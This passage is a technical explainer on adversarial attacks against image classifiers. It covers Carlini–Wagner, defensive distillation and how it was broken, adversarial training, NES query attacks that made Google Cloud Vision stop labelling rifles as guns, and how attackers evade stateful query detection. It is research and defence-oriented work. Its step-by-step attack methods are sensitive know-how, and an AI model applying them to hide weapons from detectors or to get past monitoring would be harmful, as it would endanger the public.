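The function f measures how far the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the target's logit. If these logits are 9 and 6, f is 3, and it reaches zero when the logit for the target, "hair dryer", equals the highest of the others. The constant κ is normally zero. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

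The attack then minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A larger c gives more weight to reaching the target and less to keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that worked, running a standard optimiser for 10,000 steps in each round. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 without clipping, they wrote the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can take any value. They then rounded the pixel values to the 256 levels that an image file can store. If rounding made the attack fail, they repaired the picture by adjusting one value at a time.

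They had compared seven possible functions, and the choice changed the quality of the results by up to a factor of three. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, did worst. Functions based on softmax probabilities have gradients that are tiny near the original picture and grow very quickly as the attack approaches the target. In one measurement, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original. If c is large enough to start the search, the size of the perturbation therefore has almost no effect on the search later. f does not have this problem because the target's logit changes almost linearly between the two pictures.

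Carlini and Wagner also built versions of their attack for other distance measures. They tested the ℓ∞ version on Inception v3 alongside FGSM and a multi-step attack much like PGD, using 1,000 pictures the classifier labelled correctly. The attacks had no limit on perturbation size, and the table gives the average size for the successful ones on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attack | Success, random target | Average ℓ∞ change | Success, hardest target tried | Average ℓ∞ change |
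|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2% | 0.064 | 0% | – |
| Multi-step gradient sign | 99% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.01 |

Most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking more than one step. Carlini and Wagner say that they could produce any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level in 255. The average change they report is larger, about 1.5 levels for a random target label and 2.6 for the hardest one, so their claim probably holds for some pictures but not for the typical one. No attack took longer than a few minutes per picture.

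### What other attacks add

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for the nearest wrong label. It treats the network as linear around the current picture, calculates the shortest move to a boundary with another label, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. On Inception v3, its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack.

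The saliency-map attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. It ranks pairs of pixel values by how much changing them would raise the target label's score and lower the others, changes the best pair, and repeats. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations on an image of the size Inception v3 takes, so they counted the attack as a failure on ImageNet.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the labels of many pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who also created DeepFool, described how to build one in 2016. They went through a collection of pictures and added a little to δ whenever it failed to fool the classifier, while keeping it within the budget. An attacker can prepare such a perturbation in advance and add it to new photographs without further calculation.

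AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture: two forms of PGD that set their own step sizes; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation; and Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that because Square Attack uses no gradients, a defence cannot easily inflate its score by making gradients useless. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard. Researchers still use the older attacks alongside it. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results under FGSM, PGD with 20 and with 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack.

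### How defensive distillation worked

Engineers first used distillation to make networks smaller. A large network gives each training picture a "soft label", which lists a probability for every class, and a small network learns from these labels. A handwritten 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one", which gives the small network more information than the plain label "seven" would.

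In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept the network the same size and used soft labels to make it less sensitive. They reasoned that a large gradient lets a small change in the picture greatly change the output, so training that made the gradients smaller should make adversarial examples harder to create.

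Their method changes softmax by dividing each logit by a temperature T, so that the probability of label i becomes exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). With logits of 9 and 6, the usual temperature of 1 gives 95% and 5%, and a temperature of 100 gives 50.7% and 49.3%. Defensive distillation then has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on all the training pictures at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
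3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

In the reported results, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of a saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It could also shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. On MNIST, the success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which made distillation itself appear responsible. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

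### Why the gradients vanished

The tiny gradients come from changing the temperature between training and use. During training at a temperature of 100, softmax divides every logit by 100. The network still has to give the right label a high probability, so it learns to produce logits about 100 times as large. When the temperature goes back to 1, softmax no longer scales them down. Carlini and Wagner added up the sizes of the ten logits for each picture and got an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

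Suppose the score for "revolver" is 3 higher than the score for "hair dryer" in an ordinary network and 300 higher in the distilled one. In the distilled network, softmax gives "hair dryer" a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly zero. If a small perturbation reduces the gap to 290, the probability still rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the probability is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it stops.

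But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier gives every picture the same label as before, including every adversarial example. Papernot and colleagues measured low success rates because their attack failed to find adversarial examples, but they took the low rates as a sign that such examples had become rare or farther from the original pictures. A real distilled network is not an exact multiple of an ordinary one, so experiments were needed to determine whether it had also become more robust.

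### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to softmax and making two other minor changes. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The paper appeared in July 2016, the same month as the claim about FGSM.

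Their later attack needed no modification because f uses the logits instead of the softmax output. They rebuilt the defence with the original network designs at a temperature of 100 and attacked it using all three distance measures. Every attack succeeded on 100% of the pictures, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares the average perturbation the attack needed for a randomly chosen target.

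| Distance measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the attack needed a perturbation with an ℓ2 length about 80% greater. That perturbation is still tiny. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its ℓ2 length of 0.60 changes each value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

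They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new attack, temperature had no visible effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (correlation −0.05). So attack success fell steadily in the original results because the saliency-map attack works badly when logits are large.

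Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without needing its missing gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. With κ set to 40, which requires a very confident mistake, the success rate reached 100%. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough for nearly 100%, so distillation made the transfer somewhat harder.

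Other failures were harder to explain. One version of the saliency-map attack failed even though it already used logits. It gave equal weight to all changes in the logits, including changes to labels too unlikely to affect the result, and distillation magnified those changes. FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why. An evaluation that relied on FGSM would have missed the defense's weakness even with this obvious correction.

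*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classifies defensive distillation as "gradient masking", a term for defences that hide or spoil the gradient. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), the Carlini–Wagner attack later bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found the same weakness in many later defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

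They described three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, each with its own remedy:

- The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output but uses a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- The defence changes the picture or the network at random, so the gradient is different each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
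- The defence passes the picture through a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the long calculation.

Researchers can often tell that an attack is flawed without knowing why. PGD should do better than FGSM, and an attacker with the weights should do better than one without them. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should succeed every time, because it could replace the revolver with a photograph of a hair dryer. If it fails, the attack is flawed. Defensive distillation would have failed this last check under the attacks its designers used.

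By 2020, many researchers who proposed defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got past 13 such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Their attacks were often simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but each targeted the part that the defence relied on. Testing a defence this way is difficult because no fixed list of attacks will suit every future defence. Carlini continued this line of work in 2023 by breaking another defence, AI-Guardian.

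RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tries to keep out obfuscated gradients by asking for classifiers that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation while labelling a picture. Its CIFAR-10 table still records several failures. k-Winners-Take-All, published in 2020, labelled 18.50% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 scored between 0.00% and 1.35%, although they labelled about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly.

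### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. As *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts, Madry and colleagues wrote it as a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. The inner part is an untargeted attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this damage is small. In practice, the computer alternates between the two, running PGD on each batch of pictures and then updating the weights using the altered pictures with their correct labels.

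Every PGD step needs its own gradient calculation, so with three steps per picture, each update takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary training. The main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained this way, with three steps and a budget of 4/255, and tested with 100 steps. According to Wu, Wei and colleagues in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), Madry's group suggested that only networks with more capacity than usual become resistant. Wu and colleagues also warn that adversarial training may not protect against backdoor triggers.

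The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong enough. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM examples had a robust accuracy of 61.58% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 0.00%, although it still labelled 84.89% of unaltered pictures correctly. Such a network has learned to defeat the single FGSM step without becoming robust. Measured robustness also depends on the attack used for testing. Another network in the same paper scored 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

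### Robust accuracy on the leaderboard

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. The best figures below therefore date from 2024, and newer classifiers that aren't listed may do better.

| Classifier | Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
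| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top entry, 2024 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The top CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million additional synthetic pictures, which fits the argument that robust classifiers need more data. An attacker would still succeed on about 21% of the pictures that the network normally gets right. The figure for the ImageNet network is also about 21%, but with a perturbation limit only half as large.

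The ImageNet record may be too high. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which filters out small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. *MeanSparse* claimed to raise the record for robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. When evaluators attacked the CIFAR-10 version with BPDA, its robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a claimed rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, but only 42.25% under an attack adapted to the method. The ImageNet score was measured with AutoAttack. If an adapted attack lowers it in the same way, the true figure is probably close to the original 59.56%.

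A larger model may already have beaten it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, but RobustBench does not list this network.

Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet classifiers correctly labelled on average 8.5 percentage points fewer unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. The most robust one was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary classifier of any design. A gun detector with this loss of accuracy would make more mistakes when nobody is attacking, so adversarial training only makes sense if attacks are a realistic concern.

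### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack shows only that known attacks failed, while randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that also covers attacks not yet invented. Cohen and colleagues established the method in 2019 for perturbations of limited ℓ2 length.

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that an underlying classifier gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and q the share that receive the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the result, where

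R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee works because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps so much with the old one that a clear majority cannot disappear. In practice, the defender estimates p from a large sample and uses a cautious value, which leaves a small, known chance that the certificate is wrong.

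If 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "revolver" and 1% as "hair dryer", R is 2.33σ, or 0.23 when σ is 0.1. The earlier calculation about errors in noise gave the same distance because both results follow from the same property of Gaussian noise. A single noisy copy can have an error that close to it while the majority vote is still safe.

The guaranteed distances are short. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by one step out of 255, as in the panda example, gives a length of 1.52. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to label.

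Other methods can prove robustness under an ℓ∞ budget. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, about half as many as the top entry.

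## Attacks by repeated queries, and the rifles that Google Cloud Vision labelled a helicopter

In December 2017, four MIT students who called their group LabSix altered a picture of rifles so that Google Cloud Vision no longer gave it the original gun label. Cloud Vision was a commercial service that returned a list of labels for any picture a customer sent. The students had no access to the model behind it. They sent the service slightly different pictures and used the scores it returned to work out how to change the picture next. News reports said that the service labelled the altered picture a helicopter.

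Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to what the press said about AI-Guardian six years later, because the attack made a commercial service label a picture of guns "helicopter" instead of guns. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes this attack and a separate one that made the service label two skiers "dog". Some accounts have confused the two.

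### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only the model's scores cannot calculate the gradient directly and has to estimate it by changing the picture and querying the model again. ZOO, another attack from 2017, estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. It queries the model with the value slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered, then divides the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two values.

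That takes two queries per value. Inception v3 accepts pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in all, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO saves queries by updating only some of the values at each step, but Ilyas and colleagues still estimate that such attacks need millions of queries for one ImageNet picture.

They used natural evolution strategies (NES) instead, a general optimisation method that changes all the values at once. To estimate the gradient of a score F at the current picture x, the attacker does the following:

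1. Draw a pattern u of random Gaussian noise, with one number for each pixel value.
2. Query the model twice, once with x + σu and once with x − σu, where σ is a small constant.
3. Divide the difference between the two scores by 2σ, which gives the rate at which the score changes in the direction of u.
4. Multiply the pattern u by that rate. A pattern that lowers the score gets a negative rate, so the multiplication reverses it.
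5. Repeat with new patterns and average the results.

With m patterns, and therefore 2m queries, the estimate is

∇F(x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) · uᵢ

Suppose a picture has only two values, and the score rises by 2 for each unit added to the first value and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The true gradient is (2, −1). For simplicity, let the two noise patterns be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Along the first pattern, the score changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, which contributes 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). Along the second, the rate is 2 + 1 = 3, which contributes 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3). The average of the two contributions is (2, −1), which matches the true gradient, although the attacker never changed either value on its own.

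NES doesn't need the model's derivatives because it is designed to raise the average score of many noisy copies of the picture, E[F(x + σu)], rather than the score of the picture itself. Changing x shifts the distribution of the copies, which the attacker knows exactly, so the gradient of the average is E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ, which contains only scores and noise. Querying in pairs, with u and −u, estimates the same gradient with less random error.

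For a real picture, a gradient estimate from a few queries is very rough. With 50 pairs of queries on a picture of Inception v3's size, its cosine similarity to the true gradient would typically be about 0.014. For a random direction, the similarity would typically be about 0.002 in size, and negative half the time. But every estimate contains a small correct part. Over hundreds of small steps these parts add up, much as many tiny pixel changes do in the linear account, while the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel.

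The attack then runs PGD with these estimates in place of the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues also added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The attack needed an average of 24,780 queries per ImageNet picture, with a limit of a million for each. That is less than a twentieth of what ZOO's method would need to measure one complete gradient.

MIT CSAIL, the students' own laboratory, reported this in a news item titled *Fooling Google's image-recognition AI 1000x faster*. Ilyas and colleagues claim to need two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries, so a thousandfold is the upper end of their range. They did not report time because it depends on the attacker's hardware.

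### Removing every gun label

Google Cloud Vision gave an attacker less information than Inception v3 did. It returned up to ten labels, depending on the picture. Google had not published a list of the possible labels, which seemed to number several thousand. Each label had a score that seemed to be neither a probability nor a logit, and Ilyas and colleagues could not tell what the scores meant.

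Unexplained scores are only a minor obstacle to NES, which just needs a number that changes when the picture changes. Missing labels are a bigger problem, since a label outside the returned list has no score to follow. This didn't matter at first for the rifles, because the service gave the unaltered picture several gun-related labels, including "weapon" and "firearm", so the attacker could see the scores that had to come down.

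Ilyas and colleagues therefore minimised the highest score of any label with a meaning close to "gun":

F*(x) = max of score(L, x) over all returned labels L similar to "gun"

Suppose the service scores "rifle" at 93, "firearm" at 90 and "weapon" at 85 (these numbers are invented). The attack first lowers the score for "rifle". Once that score falls below 90, "firearm" has the highest score, so the attack lowers that one instead. An attack on "rifle" alone could have left "firearm" at the top of the list, which would still have raised an alarm.

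This is close to measuring the kind of success that matters to someone hiding a gun, which ordinary success rates do not capture. Ilyas and colleagues explain the choice by saying they had no interest in making a classifier label a tabby cat as a Persian.

With a budget of 0.1, the attack produced one picture that the service no longer labelled with its original class. Ilyas and colleagues do not report how many queries this took or whether the attack failed on other pictures, so the case shows that an attacker could do this to a commercial service, but not how often the attack would succeed on pictures of guns.

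The limit on changes to the image was also fairly loose. At 0.1, it let each pixel value move by up to 25 of its 255 steps, twice as far as in the tests on Inception v3. Morris (2017) wrote in the Fortune article *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns Was a Helicopter* that people could not perceive the changes. That is probably too strong, because changes of this size can show up as grain in smooth areas such as a plain background. But nobody would have mistaken the rifles for anything else, so the picture still counts as an adversarial example.

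### Whether anyone chose "helicopter"

According to Morris, Cloud Vision labelled the picture of four machine guns as "probably a helicopter". The Firearm Blog, a trade site, identified the guns as three M16s and an M4. Readers could easily conclude that the students had chosen the label "helicopter" and forced the service to return it.

The method they describe does not support this. F* refers only to gun labels, so an attack that minimises it succeeds with any other label. The first version of the paper, from December 2017, presents the rifles under the heading "Untargeted attack". Ilyas and colleagues kept that heading and the account of the method in the second version, from April 2018. The caption under the altered picture says only that the original class had disappeared, and neither version mentions a helicopter in its text.

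The Firearm Blog, however, quotes a WIRED report that the researchers had generated their labels at random, and that "helicopter" could just as easily have been "antelope". Anish Athalye, one of the four researchers, told WIRED, "There's no bias, we didn't choose what was easy". If this applied to the rifles, "helicopter" was a target, but one picked at random.

More likely, WIRED applied a fact about the Inception v3 tests to the wrong picture. In those tests, the researchers chose target labels at random from a known list of 1,000, but they had no such list for Cloud Vision. To make the service return "helicopter", they would also have had to start from a photograph of a helicopter, as explained below, and they describe doing this only for the skiers.

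"Helicopter" was therefore almost certainly a by-product of the attack, the label that happened to score well once the gun labels were gone. Perhaps the service associated both rifles and helicopters with military scenes, but nobody has tested that explanation.

LabSix's own publicity may have added to the confusion. Its post *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), published the day after the paper, promotes the targeted attack and mentions neither guns nor helicopters. The Firearm Blog then explained the rifles by saying that the researchers had slowly superimposed a picture of a helicopter. This garbles the targeted method, which was not needed for the rifle picture.

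The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants to get a gun past a filter, but it does matter for the claim that an attacker can make a classifier label a gun as a particular fruit. The rifle picture doesn't demonstrate that much control, so the evidence for it has to come from the skiers example.

### Starting from a picture of the target

In the targeted attack, Ilyas and colleagues wanted the service to label a photograph of two skiers "dog". The service gave the original labels such as "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog". NES had no "dog" score to raise, because no small change to the photograph would bring "dog" into the list.

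They got around this by working backwards. The attack begins with a photograph of a dog, which the service already labels "dog", and gradually turns it into the photograph of the skiers without ever letting the label drop out of the list. It alternates between two operations:

- It shrinks the permitted distance ε from the skiers' photograph as far as it can while the service still returns "dog", and moves every pixel value that is now too far away to the nearest permitted value.
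- It runs several steps of PGD with NES estimates inside the new limit to raise the score for "dog", which makes room for the next reduction.

In symbols, with x for the skiers' photograph, xₜ for the altered picture after round t, and Π_ε for the operation that brings every value to within ε of x:

εₜ = the smallest ε for which "dog" is still among the labels returned for Π_ε(xₜ₋₁)

xₜ = the picture within the current limit that gets the highest score for "dog"

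A pixel value might be 200 in the skiers' photograph and 40 in the dog's. A limit of 0.6 allows it to differ from the skiers' photograph by 153 steps, so it must rise to at least 47. At 0.4 it must be at least 98, and at 0.2 at least 149. At 0.1 it must be between 175 and 225. Every value is now close to the skiers' photograph, so a person sees skiers, but the score for "dog" has stayed high enough throughout for the service to return that label.

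If the attack reduces ε too quickly, "dog" drops off the list and the attacker can no longer see its score. The attack then goes back to the previous ε and tries a smaller reduction. Ilyas and colleagues call this setting "partial information" because the attacker sees scores for only some labels.

The attack reached a distance of 0.1 on Google Cloud Vision, which labelled the skiers "dog". *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the number of queries at roughly 20,000, based on about 170 gradient estimates for one of the published samples, or about 120 queries per estimate.

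Ilyas and colleagues present this as the first targeted attack on a commercial system in the partial-information setting. The qualification matters because other researchers had already fooled image classifiers from Clarifai, Google, Amazon and other companies.

Google declined to comment in time for WIRED's article on the attack. In March 2018, a spokesperson told the magazine that the company planned to update Cloud Vision to defend against adversarial examples, according to a report reposted as *ai has hallucination problem thats* (2018).

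### What the tests on known models found

The 2017 paper's tests on open models are better evidence of the attack's reliability than a single success against Google. The table gives the results for targeted attacks.

| Test | Scores the attacker sees | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 pictures | All ten | 0.05 | 99.6% | 4,910 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 pictures | All 1,000 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 24,780 |
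| ImageNet, 1,000 pictures | Top ten only | 0.05 | 95.5% | 104,342 |
| ImageNet, 10 pictures, rotated by up to 30° | All 1,000 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 3.78 million |

Hiding 990 of the 1,000 scores meant the attack needed about four times as many queries, but lowered its success rate by less than four percentage points. Hiding most scores therefore gives a service rather little protection, as Ilyas and colleagues also found in 2018 when they let the attacker see only the top score.

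The number of queries needed varies widely between pictures. The 2018 median of 11,550 queries with all the scores is less than half the mean in this table, so most pictures need fewer queries than the mean, and a minority need many more.

An ordinary adversarial example may stop working when someone tilts the picture. To prevent this, the attack in the last row of the table raises the average score over many random rotations instead of the score of one fixed picture, and this takes more queries. The 95.7% in this row is the average share of rotated versions that received the attacker's label, so it is not directly comparable with the rows above. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the 3.78 million queries for each picture would have cost about $9,000.

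A patient attacker can send that many queries, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that commercial services limit how fast customers can send them. At an assumed limit of 10,000 queries a day, the attack on the skiers would have taken two days and the rotation-proof attack more than a year. An attacker who owns the device that runs the classifier can avoid such limits. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which an attacker can take apart to feed pictures directly to its model. An attacker could do the same with a security camera that has a built-in gun detector, if the attacker could buy the same type of camera.

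### Other ways to use scores

Later score-based attacks often do not estimate a gradient. SimBA, published in 2019, picks one direction at random, such as a single pixel value or a smooth wave pattern across the picture. It adds a small step in that direction and keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, works by similar trial and error.

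For a rifle, either attack would need only the score for "revolver" or "rifle", which a service usually returns until the attack succeeds. To stop the classifier from giving the image any gun label, the attacker could use F* instead of that score.

Another way to reduce the number of queries is to search fewer directions. *Practical Black-box Attacks on DNNs using Efficient Querying* does this by changing random groups of pixel values together, or by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which real pictures vary most. One pair of queries then covers a whole group. Untargeted single-step attacks succeeded on close to 90% of pictures, with 200 to 800 queries per picture. Multi-step attacks, both targeted and untargeted, reached 100% with around 8,000 queries per picture.

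Those figures look much better than the ImageNet ones, but the tests used the small pictures of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have far fewer values to measure. The targeted NES attack averaged 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10, so the new method did not clearly need fewer queries there. Query counts are comparable only for the same model, goal and budget, and papers seldom match on all three.

Attacks developed after ZOO needed fewer queries. One refinement of ZOO cut the mean number by at least 93%, both on small images and on ImageNet.

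### Attacks that see only labels

A service could return labels without scores. NES would then lose the scores it relies on, and labels could not easily replace them because a small change to a picture usually leaves its label the same.

Ilyas and colleagues found a way to compute a score from labels alone. The attacker adds random noise to many copies of the picture and counts how many receive the target label. If 30 of 50 copies are labelled "dog", the picture scores 60%. A small change that moves the picture further towards "dog" raises that share, even when the picture's own label does not change. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of count to defend a classifier.

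NES can use this substitute score like a real one, but each reading takes 50 queries instead of one. If a gradient estimate needs 100 readings, each step takes 5,000 queries. This 50-fold increase explains most of the difference in the 2018 results, where the median attack took 2.7 million queries with labels alone, about 54 times as many as with the top score.

Two other well-known attacks also need only labels. Like the attack on the skiers, the Boundary Attack starts from a picture that already has the wrong label. It takes small random steps towards the original picture and keeps only those that leave the label wrong, so it moves along the boundary between the two labels until it is close to the original.

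HopSkipJump makes better use of each query. It first tests points on the line between the two pictures to find where the label changes. It then adds tiny amounts of noise to copies of the picture at that point, which pushes some copies to one side of the boundary and some to the other. The attack averages the noise patterns, adding those that give the wrong label and subtracting the rest, to estimate which direction leads most directly across the boundary to the wrong label. It steps in that direction, moves back towards the original picture and repeats.

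Restricting the search to smooth, low-frequency patterns helps here as well. A Boundary Attack limited in this way fooled Google Cloud Vision with only 1,000 queries. The estimate for the skiers was 20,000, which suggests that the restriction greatly reduces the number of queries needed, although the attacks used different pictures and methods. The result also means that withholding scores is a weaker defence than the figure of 2.7 million implies.

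### Detecting the queries

All of these attacks leave a trail of repeated queries to the target. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* describes this as a common limitation of methods that estimate gradients from queries. In NES, all the queries for one estimate are the same picture with different faint noise. An ordinary customer has little reason to send a hundred near-copies of a photograph of rifles, let alone 20,000.

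A service can look for such near-copies. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a way to do this in 2019. Their detector turns each query into a short list of numbers designed to stay almost the same when someone alters the picture slightly, and compares this list with those of the customer's earlier queries. If a new query is too close to several old ones, the service flags the account. Such defences are called "stateful" because they keep a record of earlier queries instead of checking each picture on its own.

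An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts. Blacklight, a 2022 system, therefore compares queries from all customers. It stores compact fingerprints of the pictures, which makes the comparison fast enough for a large service. It can reject suspicious queries without identifying who sent them.

Both approaches depend on a threshold for how similar two pictures may be. If the threshold is too strict, the service will flag innocent customers who send consecutive frames of a video or several shots of the same scene. A looser threshold lets more of an attacker's queries go undetected.

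In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues described an adaptive attack on stateful defences, which detect attacks by looking for similar queries. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid being flagged as similar. The attack then uses larger noise and larger steps to make its real queries just different enough. Against several stateful defences, this raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on multiple datasets.

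Detection still has some value, because larger noise makes each estimate less accurate and an attacker who must avoid notice will usually need more queries. It does not help against an attacker who builds the adversarial example on a different model and sends it to the service once.

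## Attacks carried over from another model to commercial systems

An adversarial example made for one model often fools other models that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transfer. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model they have, called a surrogate, and then submits the altered image to the target model. Transfer probably works because models trained on similar photographs learn many of the same non-robust features.

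### Training a substitute

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one. Papernot and colleagues described how in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They submitted synthetic inputs to the target model and trained their own network, the substitute, on the labels it returned. They then ran a white-box attack on the substitute. The two models' gradients were correlated, so perturbations that fooled the substitute also tended to fool the target. Defences that degrade the target's gradients did not stop the attack, because it used the substitute's gradients instead.

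A model hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the altered inputs. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, and these two attacks needed labels for only 800 inputs, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). The substitute could be a different kind of model from the target. For example, a neural network or a logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, could stand in for a decision tree or a support vector machine.

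These rates are weak evidence about the companies' own image classifiers, because Papernot and colleagues attacked models they had created in their own accounts. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service was the Prediction API, which trains a model on the customer's data, not Cloud Vision. Papernot and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success.

### Why a chosen label rarely carries over

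Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied transfer between large models on a large dataset. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred easily, but targeted ones made with existing methods almost never caused another model to predict the target label.

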